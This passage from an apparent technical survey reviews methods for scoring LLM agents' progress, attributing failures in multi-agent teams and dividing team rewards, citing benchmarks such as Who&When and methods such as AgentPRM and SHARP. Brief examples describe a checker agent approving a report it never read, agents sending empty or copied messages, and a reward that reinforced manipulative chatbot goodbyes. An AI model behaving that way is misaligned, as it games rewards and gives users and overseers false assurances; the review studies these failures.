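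The chance of success depends on the agent. For an agent that rarely notices it is on the wrong page, it might fall from 0.50 to 0.10 after the same first click. It can also fall through bad luck, such as a site crash. Reinforcement learning therefore often uses the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over what the environment might do next.

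Scores for separate steps can't simply be multiplied to give the chance that the whole task succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves this with a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0% if each step succeeds only when the other fails.

### Counting subgoals

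The simplest way to approximate progress is to write down subgoals and count how many the agent has met. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, turned the answer keys of τ²-bench and ToolSandbox, another tool-use benchmark, into short notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For a task with subgoals $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a trajectory $\tau$,

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J(g_j, \tau),$$

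where $J$ is 1 if a judge decides that the agent met the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The judge decides several times, and the majority counts.

For the lamp refund, the subgoals might be to find the order, work out the amount, show it to the customer, get her agreement and send the money. An agent that has done the first four scores 0.8. An agent that has done the first three and then sent the money without her agreement also scores 0.8, although it can no longer fix that mistake. The formula weights every subgoal equally and measures the fraction completed, which can differ greatly from the chance of success.

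Chong and colleagues also assume that a subgoal stays met once the agent has met it. That is reasonable for "show the amount", but an agent can book the right flight and later cancel it by mistake. And because the judge's only input is the trajectory, it can miss a failed database change that produced no error message.

A progress measure can also take into account the order in which an agent completes subgoals. One of the paper's measures, the area under the curve of progress against conversation turns, rewards early progress. Another divides the final progress by the number of turns needed to reach it, so it doesn't depend on the order. In one ToolSandbox task, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 both scored 0.20 on progress per turn, but Mistral Nemo's area was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. Mistral Nemo called its tools first and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first.

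The area measure could therefore encourage an agent to act before it knows what the user wants. Acting early may be harmless in a search, but the lamp customer asked to see the amount before anyone sent it. Both measures also depend on the user. GPT-4.1's best progress per turn on easy airline tasks was 0.80 with a simulated expert and 0.50 with a simulated novice who gave incomplete instructions, even though it met every subgoal in its best runs with both.

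### A critic for promise and progress

AgentPRM estimates the chance of success directly. It is a critic that reads the attempt so far and a proposed action, and returns a number. Xi and colleagues call this number promise. It estimates $Q(s_t,a_t)$, the chance that the agent will succeed if it takes the action and then continues as usual. Progress is the difference between one step's promise and the previous step's, and training penalizes errors in both:

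$$L = L_{\text{promise}} + \beta L_{\text{progress}}.$$

Suppose the true promise rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but the critic estimates 0.70 and 0.72. Each estimate is within 0.10 of the true value, but the estimated progress is only 0.02 instead of 0.20. The second term penalizes this error.

The difference between two promises equals the advantage only if the same action always has the same result. This holds in the simulators Xi and colleagues used, but a real customer may answer the same question in different ways.

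The critic needs a label for every step, and an older method gets these labels by restarting the agent. In Xi and colleagues' version, the agent makes 16 new attempts from each step, and the step is labeled 1 if any of them succeeds. This takes a lot of computation, and the labels are crude. A step from which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time would still be labeled 1 about 81% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{16}$).

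AgentPRM instead uses 16 complete attempts at each task, without restarts. The last step's label is the attempt's result. Each earlier label blends that result with the critic's current estimates for later steps, so the labels improve as the critic does. This is a form of temporal-difference learning. It needs no human labels, but it does need a success or failure signal from the simulator for each attempt.

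Xi and colleagues tested the critic on WebShop (a simulated online shop), BabyAI (a grid world) and TextCraft (crafting items with Minecraft recipes). The table shows results for a small agent, Qwen2.5-3B. In the search, the agent proposed eight actions for each of eight partial attempts, and the critic chose which eight to continue. WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates in percent, and BabyAI figures are average rewards out of 100.

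| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Critic trained on outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Critic trained on promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The WebShop gain is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 test tasks, but the progress term added almost nothing on BabyAI. On WebShop, the restart method used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM to produce its labels and reached 70.5%, somewhat below AgentPRM's result.

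This kind of search requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulated shop can be reset, but an agent handling real payments can't try eight refunds and keep the best. Xi and colleagues also had the critic choose among complete attempts. They report that AgentPRM was about eight times as compute-efficient as the other critics on average. Complete attempts would also have to run in a safe environment.

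### A score from two versions of a model

A critic like AgentPRM needs many attempts with known results. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a score that needs none, because it compares two versions of a model that already exist. Developers usually train a model by reinforcement learning from an earlier version, called the reference. The training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

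$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right],$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the model's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected future reward after action $a$, minus later penalties. For a given state, the best probabilities are

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},$$

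where $Z(s)$ makes them add up to 1. Training therefore raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward. Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s)$. Substituting this back into the objective shows that $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the value of the state before the action, $V^*(s)$. The result is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

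Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. Suppose an airline agent's reference model looks up the fare rules with probability 0.2, and the trained model does so with probability 0.6. The log ratio is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If training lowered the probability of cancelling the flight immediately from 0.5 to 0.1, the log ratio for that action would be $\log 0.2 \approx -1.6$. The value of $\beta$ is usually unknown, but it multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The derivation also allows for unpredictable customers and tools, because $Q^*$ averages over their responses.

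The result is exact only if the trained model is the best possible solution to the training problem and the reference is the one used in training. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. Companies often publish a base model and a final model but not the versions in between, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the base model as a stand-in for the reference. Many training methods also have no explicit penalty and instead limit how far each update can move the model, though many small updates can still add up to a large change. The paper shows that a model close to the reference has a small penalty, but that doesn't make it the best solution.

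In a controlled test, the score's usefulness depended heavily on the reference. The researchers trained a model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so they knew the true reference. When they used it to score 128 attempts from each starting position, they could always select a successful one. Using the base model as a stand-in beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

### Choosing among attempts with the progress advantage

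The main test used published models on four agent benchmarks, including WebShop and τ²-bench's airline tasks. The agent made eight attempts at each task, and each method chose one of them. The table gives average success rates.

| Choice among eight attempts | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best other scoring method | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
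| Perfect | 45.4% | 67.5% |

These figures are optimistic. The formula scores single tokens, so a developer has to combine the scores within each step and then across steps, for example by taking the average or the minimum. Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining them and reported the best one for each model and benchmark. Since the airline set has only 50 tasks, some combinations will look good by chance. With one fixed combination, the progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods, but the paper doesn't report its success rate.

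The progress advantage was also tested as a predictor of whether single attempts at τ²-bench tasks had succeeded, and compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On airline tasks, the progress advantage had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the judge. On retail tasks, the judge did better, at 0.82 compared with about 0.7.

A fairer test of the log ratio also chooses among the same 25 combinations when scoring with each model's probabilities alone. In that test, the average AUC was 0.73 for the ratio, 0.70 for the reference model alone and 0.68 for the trained model alone. Comparing the two models seems to help, but much of the ratio's apparent lead over simpler scores may come from choosing the combination.

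Oh and colleagues also trained their own version of AgentPRM for WebShop. It chose a successful attempt for 33 of 100 tasks, while the progress advantage chose one for 35. They say that AgentPRM "largely underperforms", but a difference of two tasks can't establish that.

### What the score inherits from training

The progress advantage measures how much more likely training made an action, so a flawed training reward produces a flawed score. For example, Meta's reward for predicted hearts made its chatbot's goodbyes up to 3.9 times as common. A score that compared the chatbot with and without that reward would tend to give a goodbye about $\log 3.9 \approx 1.4$, as if the goodbye had brought the user closer to her goal.

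Such a score can still reveal an action that the agent took even though training discouraged it, but not a bad habit that the agent learned from training. Scoring with a different company's model would help only where the two training rewards had different flaws. The experiments by Oh and colleagues did not include a model with a known flaw in its reward.

The wording of an action may also affect the score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) found that reward models using the same kind of log ratio rely more on superficial features of the text than models with a separate output for the score, and that they often do worse on unfamiliar data.

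### Agents that review their own progress

An agent could also estimate its own progress, but simply asking for an estimate can lower its success rate. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two models state their progress on WebShop before every action. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had already selected.

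The models did better, at 59.6% and 47.3%, when they were first given examples that the same model had annotated with progress figures once the outcome was known. Examples with random progress figures gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the gain came from the examples themselves.

The training method RePro builds on this use of hindsight. The agent estimates its progress while it works. Once it knows the result, it reviews the attempt and gives each step a new estimate $p_t$ between 0 and 1. Each step earns a reward of $0.1(p_{t+1} - p_t)$ in addition to the reward for the task. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to at most 0.1. The agent can earn up to 0.5 more when its original estimates agree with the review, so most of the added reward available is for consistency.

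On WebShop, three Qwen2.5 models trained with RePro had average success rates of 76% to 80%, compared with 67% to 75% for ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent also stated its progress. RePro first trains the agent on examples annotated by a stronger model. With those examples but without the progress rewards, the best results were 4.7 to 6.6 points lower, so the rewards seem to help. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the smallest model improved from 78% to 96%. The largest reached 97.5%, but a much simpler method that only penalized badly formatted progress statements reached 97.8%.

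These gains don't show that the progress estimates are accurate, and no true values exist to compare them with. RePro's reviews separate successful from failed attempts better than the baseline's estimates do, but the reviews are written with knowledge of the result. An agent can also be wrong throughout an attempt, as when one mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, estimated its progress at 100% and bought it.

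*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to divide the final reward into step scores that add up to it. Many divisions have the same total, so the model must learn from many attempts which steps tend to appear in successes. On ALFWorld, the full method succeeded on 79.1% of tasks. Without the step scores, and with only a bonus for actions that the environment could execute, it still succeeded on 77.6%.

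### Comparing the approaches

| | Subgoal count | AgentPRM | Progress advantage | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Written subgoals for each task | Many attempts with known results | None beyond the two models | Annotated examples, then attempts with known results |
| Main cost | Several judge calls per subgoal | Training a critic | Running two models over the record | Training the agent |
| Access to model internals | None | The critic's, not the agent's | Token probabilities from both scoring models | The agent's weights |
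| New tasks | Need new subgoals | Xi and colleagues trained it for each kind of task | Worked on several benchmarks, but the best way to combine scores varied | Ma and colleagues trained it separately for each environment |

A company that rents its agent's model from another developer usually can't change the weights or see all the probabilities, so it can't use RePro. It could still use the progress advantage by scoring with a different, open model. When Gemma 4 4B scored airline attempts by two Qwen models, its AUCs were 0.75 and 0.73. Training a critic like AgentPRM is harder for such a company because the training requires results that a live service rarely records.

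These scores can also be less reliable early in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's confidence midway through a long search poorly predicts the result, because the agent may later change direction. Confidence at the final step was more informative, so the paper recommends retrying after the agent finishes instead of interrupting it. Similarly, on τ²-bench's retail tasks, the progress advantage did not separate successful from failed attempts until near the end. On airline tasks it separated them from the start, so a developer would need to test how early a warning is reliable for each kind of task.

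## Finding which agent in a team caused a failure

Scores such as the progress advantage rate each step of an attempt, but a developer whose team of agents has failed wants to know which agent to fix. In the lamp example, the payments agent sent 80 dollars because the intake agent had written "lamps" instead of "lamp". Changing the payments agent's instructions would not stop the intake agent from repeating the mistake. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure.

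*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) proposed automating this search and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs on general assistant tasks. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of them, with about nine steps on average. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team led by an orchestrator, and run from 5 to 130 steps.

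Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log and explained what went wrong. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled those cases together. The published labels don't show which ones were uncertain, so a judge's disagreement with a label may be reasonable.

### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that the agent acting at step $t$ had acted correctly, that everything before $t$ stayed the same, and that the run then continued from there. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. Step $t$ is a decisive error if the original run failed and the corrected one would have succeeded. The target is the earliest such step,

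$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\},$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$. Other steps may contain errors too, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReCast*.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest direct flight from Vienna to Lisbon on 3 May with a checked bag included. The correct answer is 120 euros.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting it save the run? |
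|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked for the cheapest direct flight that day, leaving out the bag | Yes |
| 2 | Searcher | Found fares of 89 and 105 euros without a bag, and 120 euros with one | Nothing to correct |
| 3 | Selector | Chose the fare of 89 euros | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Confirmed that 89 euros was the lowest fare | Yes |
| 5 | Reporter | Told the user that the cheapest flight costs 89 euros | Yes |

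The wrong answer appears at step 5, but the reporter only passed on what it had received. The earliest decisive error is at step 1, so the planner is responsible. If the developer fixes only the reporter, the planner will keep dropping conditions, and the reporter will have to catch each omission.

The Who&When annotators read the logs and judged what would have happened if a step had been corrected, but nobody reran the logs with corrected steps to check. Shen and colleagues showed, by restarting coding agents, that such judgments can be wrong. The annotators' guidelines also differ from the formula, because their target is the most serious mistake rather than the earliest decisive one. In the flight log, an annotator could reasonably think that the checker's mistake was more serious than the planner's.

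### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures. In the first, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to contain the decisive error. The third is a binary search, in which the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this within that half until one step is left.

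The number of tokens each procedure uses depends on how much text the judge has to read. For a log of 30 equally long steps, the judge reads 30 steps in the first procedure. In binary search, it reads 30, then 15, then about 8 and so on, or roughly 60 in total. In the step-by-step procedure, it rereads all the earlier steps each time, so if it stops at step 20, it has read 210 in total. Zhang and colleagues found that binary search used about twice as many tokens as a single reading, and the step-by-step procedure about five times as many.

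The headline figures were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% in identifying the step. The table breaks the results down by type of log. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compiled these figures in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, partly from published results and partly from their own runs. The judge did not know the correct answer to the task.

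| Procedure | CaptainAgent logs: agent / step | Magentic-One logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% / 19.1% | 12.0% / 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 59.5% / 15.9% | 48.3% / 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% / 17.8% | 34.3% / 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% / 16.6% | 36.2% / 6.9% |

On the shorter logs, all three procedures found the step that caused the failure less often than a random choice would. Reading the whole log was by far the best way to find the agent responsible, probably because the judge could see how the run ended and work back from there. A step-by-step judge has to assess the planner's instruction before seeing any of its consequences. A binary search can't return to a half it has ruled out, so if the visible fault at the end leads the judge to choose the second half, the search will never go back to the planner.

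These are results for GPT-4o, so they show what judges could do in 2025. Newer models do much better.

### What the judge can see

Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. The flight log therefore doesn't show whether the selector saw the user's original request and ignored the bag, or saw only the planner's instruction and followed it correctly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark with 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding system SWE-Agent. It records every agent's input as well as its output, along with the team's configuration and code. They also removed parts of the record and measured the effect on a GPT-4o judge that could look up individual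 steps.

| Record given to the judge | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% gain in step accuracy, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. The judge still names the wrong step in 70% of cases. But logging the inputs takes a developer little work, and in this test it helped the judge find the right step more than the system's description did.

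The judge could also test a suspected step by rerunning the team from that step with a changed input and observing the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The reruns stop before the task is finished, so they show whether the agents' behaviour improved but not whether the run would have succeeded.

Judges seem to have much more trouble finding a mistake when its effects appear long after it. In Magentic-One's runs, judges found the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it fell in the first third. An early planning mistake may look sensible until a search fails many steps later.

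Scores on TraceElephant can't be compared directly with scores on Who&When, because the two benchmarks define the decisive step differently and count steps differently. Who&When splits the orchestrator's choice of the next speaker into several steps.

### Following an error through the log

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues published EMFA, a method that tries to separate the origin of an error from the steps that pass it on. A model first finds the step where the failure becomes visible and maps which steps used information from which others. It then works backwards from there to collect the steps that contributed to the failure, and forwards through those to mark where an error entered, where it was passed on and where it was corrected. In the flight log, EMFA should mark the planner as introducing the missing bag, the selector and the checker as passing it on, and the reporter as exposing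 it.

Some failures have no such chain, for example when agents repeat the same useless search until time runs out. EMFA looks for these loops separately. It ends up with at most four candidate steps, and the model then judges, again without a rerun, whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

With GPT-4o, EMFA found the step in 50.0% of the CaptainAgent logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on the CaptainAgent logs to 33.3%, and removing the tracing of errors lowered it to 13.5%. However, EMFA also includes rules for deciding, for example, between the author of a plan and the agent that carried it out, so some of the gain may come from matching whom this benchmark's annotators tend to blame.

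Newer models reach similar accuracy without these methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly on part of Who&When.

| Judge | CaptainAgent logs: agent / step | Magentic-One logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% / 50.8% | 57.1% / 25.0% |
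| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% / 52.4% | 67.9% / 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. EMFA's figures cover all 184 logs, while the percentages for the other models imply test sets of about 63 and 28 logs. The margins of error for those smaller sets are around 12 and 18 points, which is too wide to rank the newer models. The newer models also ran through Cursor's agent software, which may have helped them work through long logs.

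On the Magentic-One logs, the five large models that Zheng and colleagues tested found the step in 25% to 39% of cases, and the seven small ones in at most 11%. This gap seems larger than the modest advantage they describe.

The small models may still hold more useful information than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the decisive step from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the CaptainAgent logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Part of this difference may come from training, because the classifier learned from labelled examples that the prompted model had not seen.

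### Naming several faulty agents

In August 2026, Jiang, Ran and colleagues trained a small model for attribution, *ASCon*. It represents each step together with the steps before and after it, and each agent by everything that agent did. It combines the two to judge a step in light of the agent's role. ASCon identifies one agent and one step in the first of its two tasks, and in the second it may identify several faulty agents and the type of mistake each one made.

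On the task with several faults, ASCon identified faulty agents about as well as an earlier trained model, with F1 scores of 86.5% and 86.6% respectively. It was better at matching each agent to the right type of mistake, scoring 31.8% compared with the earlier model's 17.9%.

ASCon got its best results for a single culprit on TracerTraj, with an accuracy of 81.0% for the agent and 63.3% for the step. That dataset was labeled automatically, by replaying runs with changes and inserting faults, according to *AgenTracer*. ASCon had also been trained on other runs from TracerTraj. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy fell to 45.7% for the agent and 20.1% for the step.

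ASCon was more useful there as an aid to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone found the responsible agent in 58.7% of all 184 logs and the step in 22.3%. With ASCon's predictions added to its prompt, those figures rose to 67.4% and 43.5%. EMFA's results, weighted by the number of logs, average 69.0% and 44.6%, so two quite different methods reach nearly the same accuracy.

### When no single agent is to blame

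In the flight log, any one of four corrections would have made the run succeed. Choosing the planner because it acted first is a convention, and it tends to put the blame on agents that act early. This convention suits a developer who wants to stop errors at the source. But if the planner handles thousands of kinds of request and the checker has one simple job, fixing the checker may prevent more failures with less work.

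Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker would be at fault, provided that its job included comparing the result with the user's request. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, the run can still be recovered until that agent misses it. Taken literally, their formula would often select the last step, since the reporter could in principle have reread the request too. The answer therefore depends largely on the agents' assigned roles, and on whether somebody has written those roles down clearly.

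Using this definition, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they discussed their labels. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) People can apply the definition fairly consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that it suits every developer.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) drops the assumption that each failure can be traced to a single step. Three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs by CaptainAgent and Magentic-One and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason for the disagreement is that people have different ideas of how the task should have gone. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched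 the web first will see a mistake where another sees a reasonable attempt to write code.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, and scores a judge on how well it reproduces the ranking. In the flight log, if all three experts marked the planner, two marked the checker and one marked the selector, the developer would look at them in that order. Some disagreements may come from oversight rather than a different point of view, however. The Magentic-One runs took an expert about half an hour each, and someone reading 33 steps may overlook a mistake.

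In and colleagues also argue that earlier judges scored badly because of the benchmarks, not because they lacked ability. On MP-Bench's ranking score, where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. But this score gives partial credit for listing plausible steps, which is easier than naming the decisive one. Newer models also score higher on Who&When, whose labels did not change, which suggests that the earlier judges' weaker ability was a large part of the problem.

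Researchers can avoid much of the ambiguity by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserts an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs where the source of the failure is known. These labels are much more reliable than a reader's opinion, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

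Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs by tool-using agents and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that must always name an agent would have blamed one in each of those 12 runs.

### Starting from a known failure

All of these methods assume someone already knows the run failed. Every log in Who&When and TraceElephant comes from a failed run. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro also starts from a failed run and doesn't test whether a judge could have predicted the failure while the agents were still working. Giving the judge the correct answer also helps. Without it, the step accuracy of Chen and colleagues' judge fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

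In a live service, an evaluator has to find the failures before they can be attributed, so its errors affect the attributions. The evaluator in the first section's example flagged 36 of 100 refund cases, of which 30 had really failed. If an attribution method found the right step in 45% of those 30, about the best result on all of Who&When, about 14 of the developer's 36 reports would be correct. Six of the 36 would attribute a failure to an agent in a case that had not failed.

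Attribution also misses mistakes that another agent corrected. If the checker had noticed the missing bag, the user would have received the right answer and nobody would have examined the log, even though the planner had made the same mistake. Finding such mistakes would require a method that also scores each agent's part in successful runs.

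## Dividing a team's reward among its agents

To train a team or decide which of its agents are worth running, a developer needs to know what each agent contributed to the team's successes and failures. The team earns one score, and credit assignment means turning it into a score for each agent.

The simplest solution is to give every agent the team's score. Suppose a researcher, a writer and a checker produce a report that scores 1. The checker replies "looks good" without reading the report but also gets 1, so training makes that reply more likely. On the next task, the researcher finds the right figures, the writer copies one of them wrongly, and the report scores 0. The researcher also gets 0, so training makes its careful work less likely.

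Idle agents appear in practice. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes pairs of models trained together in which one model sometimes sent an empty message or merely copied its partner's message.

Rewarding each agent for its own success causes other problems. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a team that searches documents for contradictions. Two members report the same real contradiction, and a third makes only wrong claims. A shared reward gives the third member as much as the others, while individual rewards give both finders full credit for one discovery. Individual rewards can also undermine cooperation, as Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found in *s³* for teams whose members had to exchange information.

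### Comparing the team with and without an agent

A counterfactual method asks what the team would have scored if an agent had been absent. Let $v(S)$ be the average score when only the agents in the group $S$ take part. For a team of a researcher and a writer, suppose that

$$v(\text{none}) = 0, \quad v(\text{researcher}) = 0.2, \quad v(\text{writer}) = 0.3, \quad v(\text{both}) = 0.8.$$

Leave-one-out credit is the full team's score minus the score without the agent. If $N$ is the whole team, then

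$$\text{credit}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The researcher gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the writer gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. These add up to 1.1, more than the team earned, because part of the value arises only when the two work together and leave-one-out counts that part twice. The method can also give too little credit. If two researchers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero.

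The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the team's reward on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Writer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, then writer | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Writer, then researcher | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |
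| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two credits now add up to 0.8. For a team of $n$ agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before agent $i$. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, list the properties that make this division fair. The credits add up to the team's score, agents with equal effects get equal credit, and an agent that never changes the score gets nothing. An agent that makes the team worse can get negative credit.

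The Shapley value can also reward an agent whose own result looks bad. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a room in which one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave and collect 10. Neither can gain anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each agent half of the 9 they earn together. The agent that leaves should therefore transfer 5.5 to the other.

### When a judge overrates part of the team

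These calculations require scores for teams that nobody intends to use. Suppose the judge gives too much weight to fluent prose and scores the reports the writer produces alone at 0.6 instead of 0.3, but its other scores are correct. The researcher now adds only 0.2 when it joins the writer, so its Shapley value falls from 0.35 to (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.20. The writer's Shapley value rises from 0.45 to (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60.

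The team's reports are the same and still score 0.8. But a developer who wanted to save money might now drop the researcher, expecting the score to fall to 0.6, when it would really fall to 0.3.

With two agents, the Shapley value shifts credit equal to half of such an error from one agent to the other. Leave-one-out keeps the writer's credit at 0.6 but lowers the researcher's by the full 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. A developer could easily miss the mistake, because no customer receives the lone writer's reports. The judge may also be less reliable on these reports, since a report written without research can contain confident claims with little evidence.

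### The cost of reruns

Leave-one-out needs one extra run for each agent. An exact Shapley value needs a score for every possible group of agents, and the number of groups doubles with each agent added. For three agents, that means 7 runs including the original, compared with 4 for leave-one-out, and for nine agents, 511 compared with 10. Because agents' answers vary between runs, a reliable estimate may also need several runs per group.

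Yang and colleagues propose replaying the original record up to the missing agent's first turn. The remaining agents continue from there while the missing one does nothing or follows a fixed baseline. This saves the most work when the missing agent first acts late in the attempt. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea. Like any rerun, this method requires a safe environment.

### SHARP: hiding one worker's output

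SHARP, a training method described in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026), avoids most of these runs. In its experiments, a planner divides a question into subtasks and gives them to workers that search the web or run code. The planner and workers all use the same model with different instructions. After an attempt, the method hides one worker's output, keeps the rest of the record and has the model answer again. The worker's credit is the original result minus the new one, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

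The paper calculates each worker's credit with a leave-one-out formula, although it describes the credit as based on the Shapley value. As a result, two workers that find the same fact may both get nothing. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

Each agent's reward combines the team's result, its own credit and the share of its tool calls that were valid:

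$$0.9 \times \text{team result} + 0.9 \times \text{credit} + 0.1 \times \text{tool score}.$$

Leaving aside the tool score, a worker earns 1.8 if its output turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0.9 if the answer was right either way, and −0.9 if its output turned a right answer into a wrong one.

In one example, the question was what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the largest group. A search worker found the answer, 92%. With that output hidden, the model guessed 85%, so the worker earned credit.

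In another example, which the paper presents as a case of a harmful worker, the team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the team gave that answer. Without the worker, the model answered "Democratic-Republican", which was apparently what the answer key expected, so the worker got negative credit for an accurate report. Under a shared reward, a mistake in the answer key would also have lowered the team's score, but it would not have singled out the worker for blame.

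With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, the best method that used only a shared reward. The paper's headline gain of 14% is relative and averaged over several multi-agent systems. The relative gain over MATPO is about 6%. Most of the improvement came from MuSiQue, which also supplied the training questions. Accuracy there rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, but the test had only 200 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

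Hiding outputs also slowed training. The average batch took 1,345 seconds with credit for every worker and 684 seconds without it. The trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which could make up for the slower training if the team handles enough questions.

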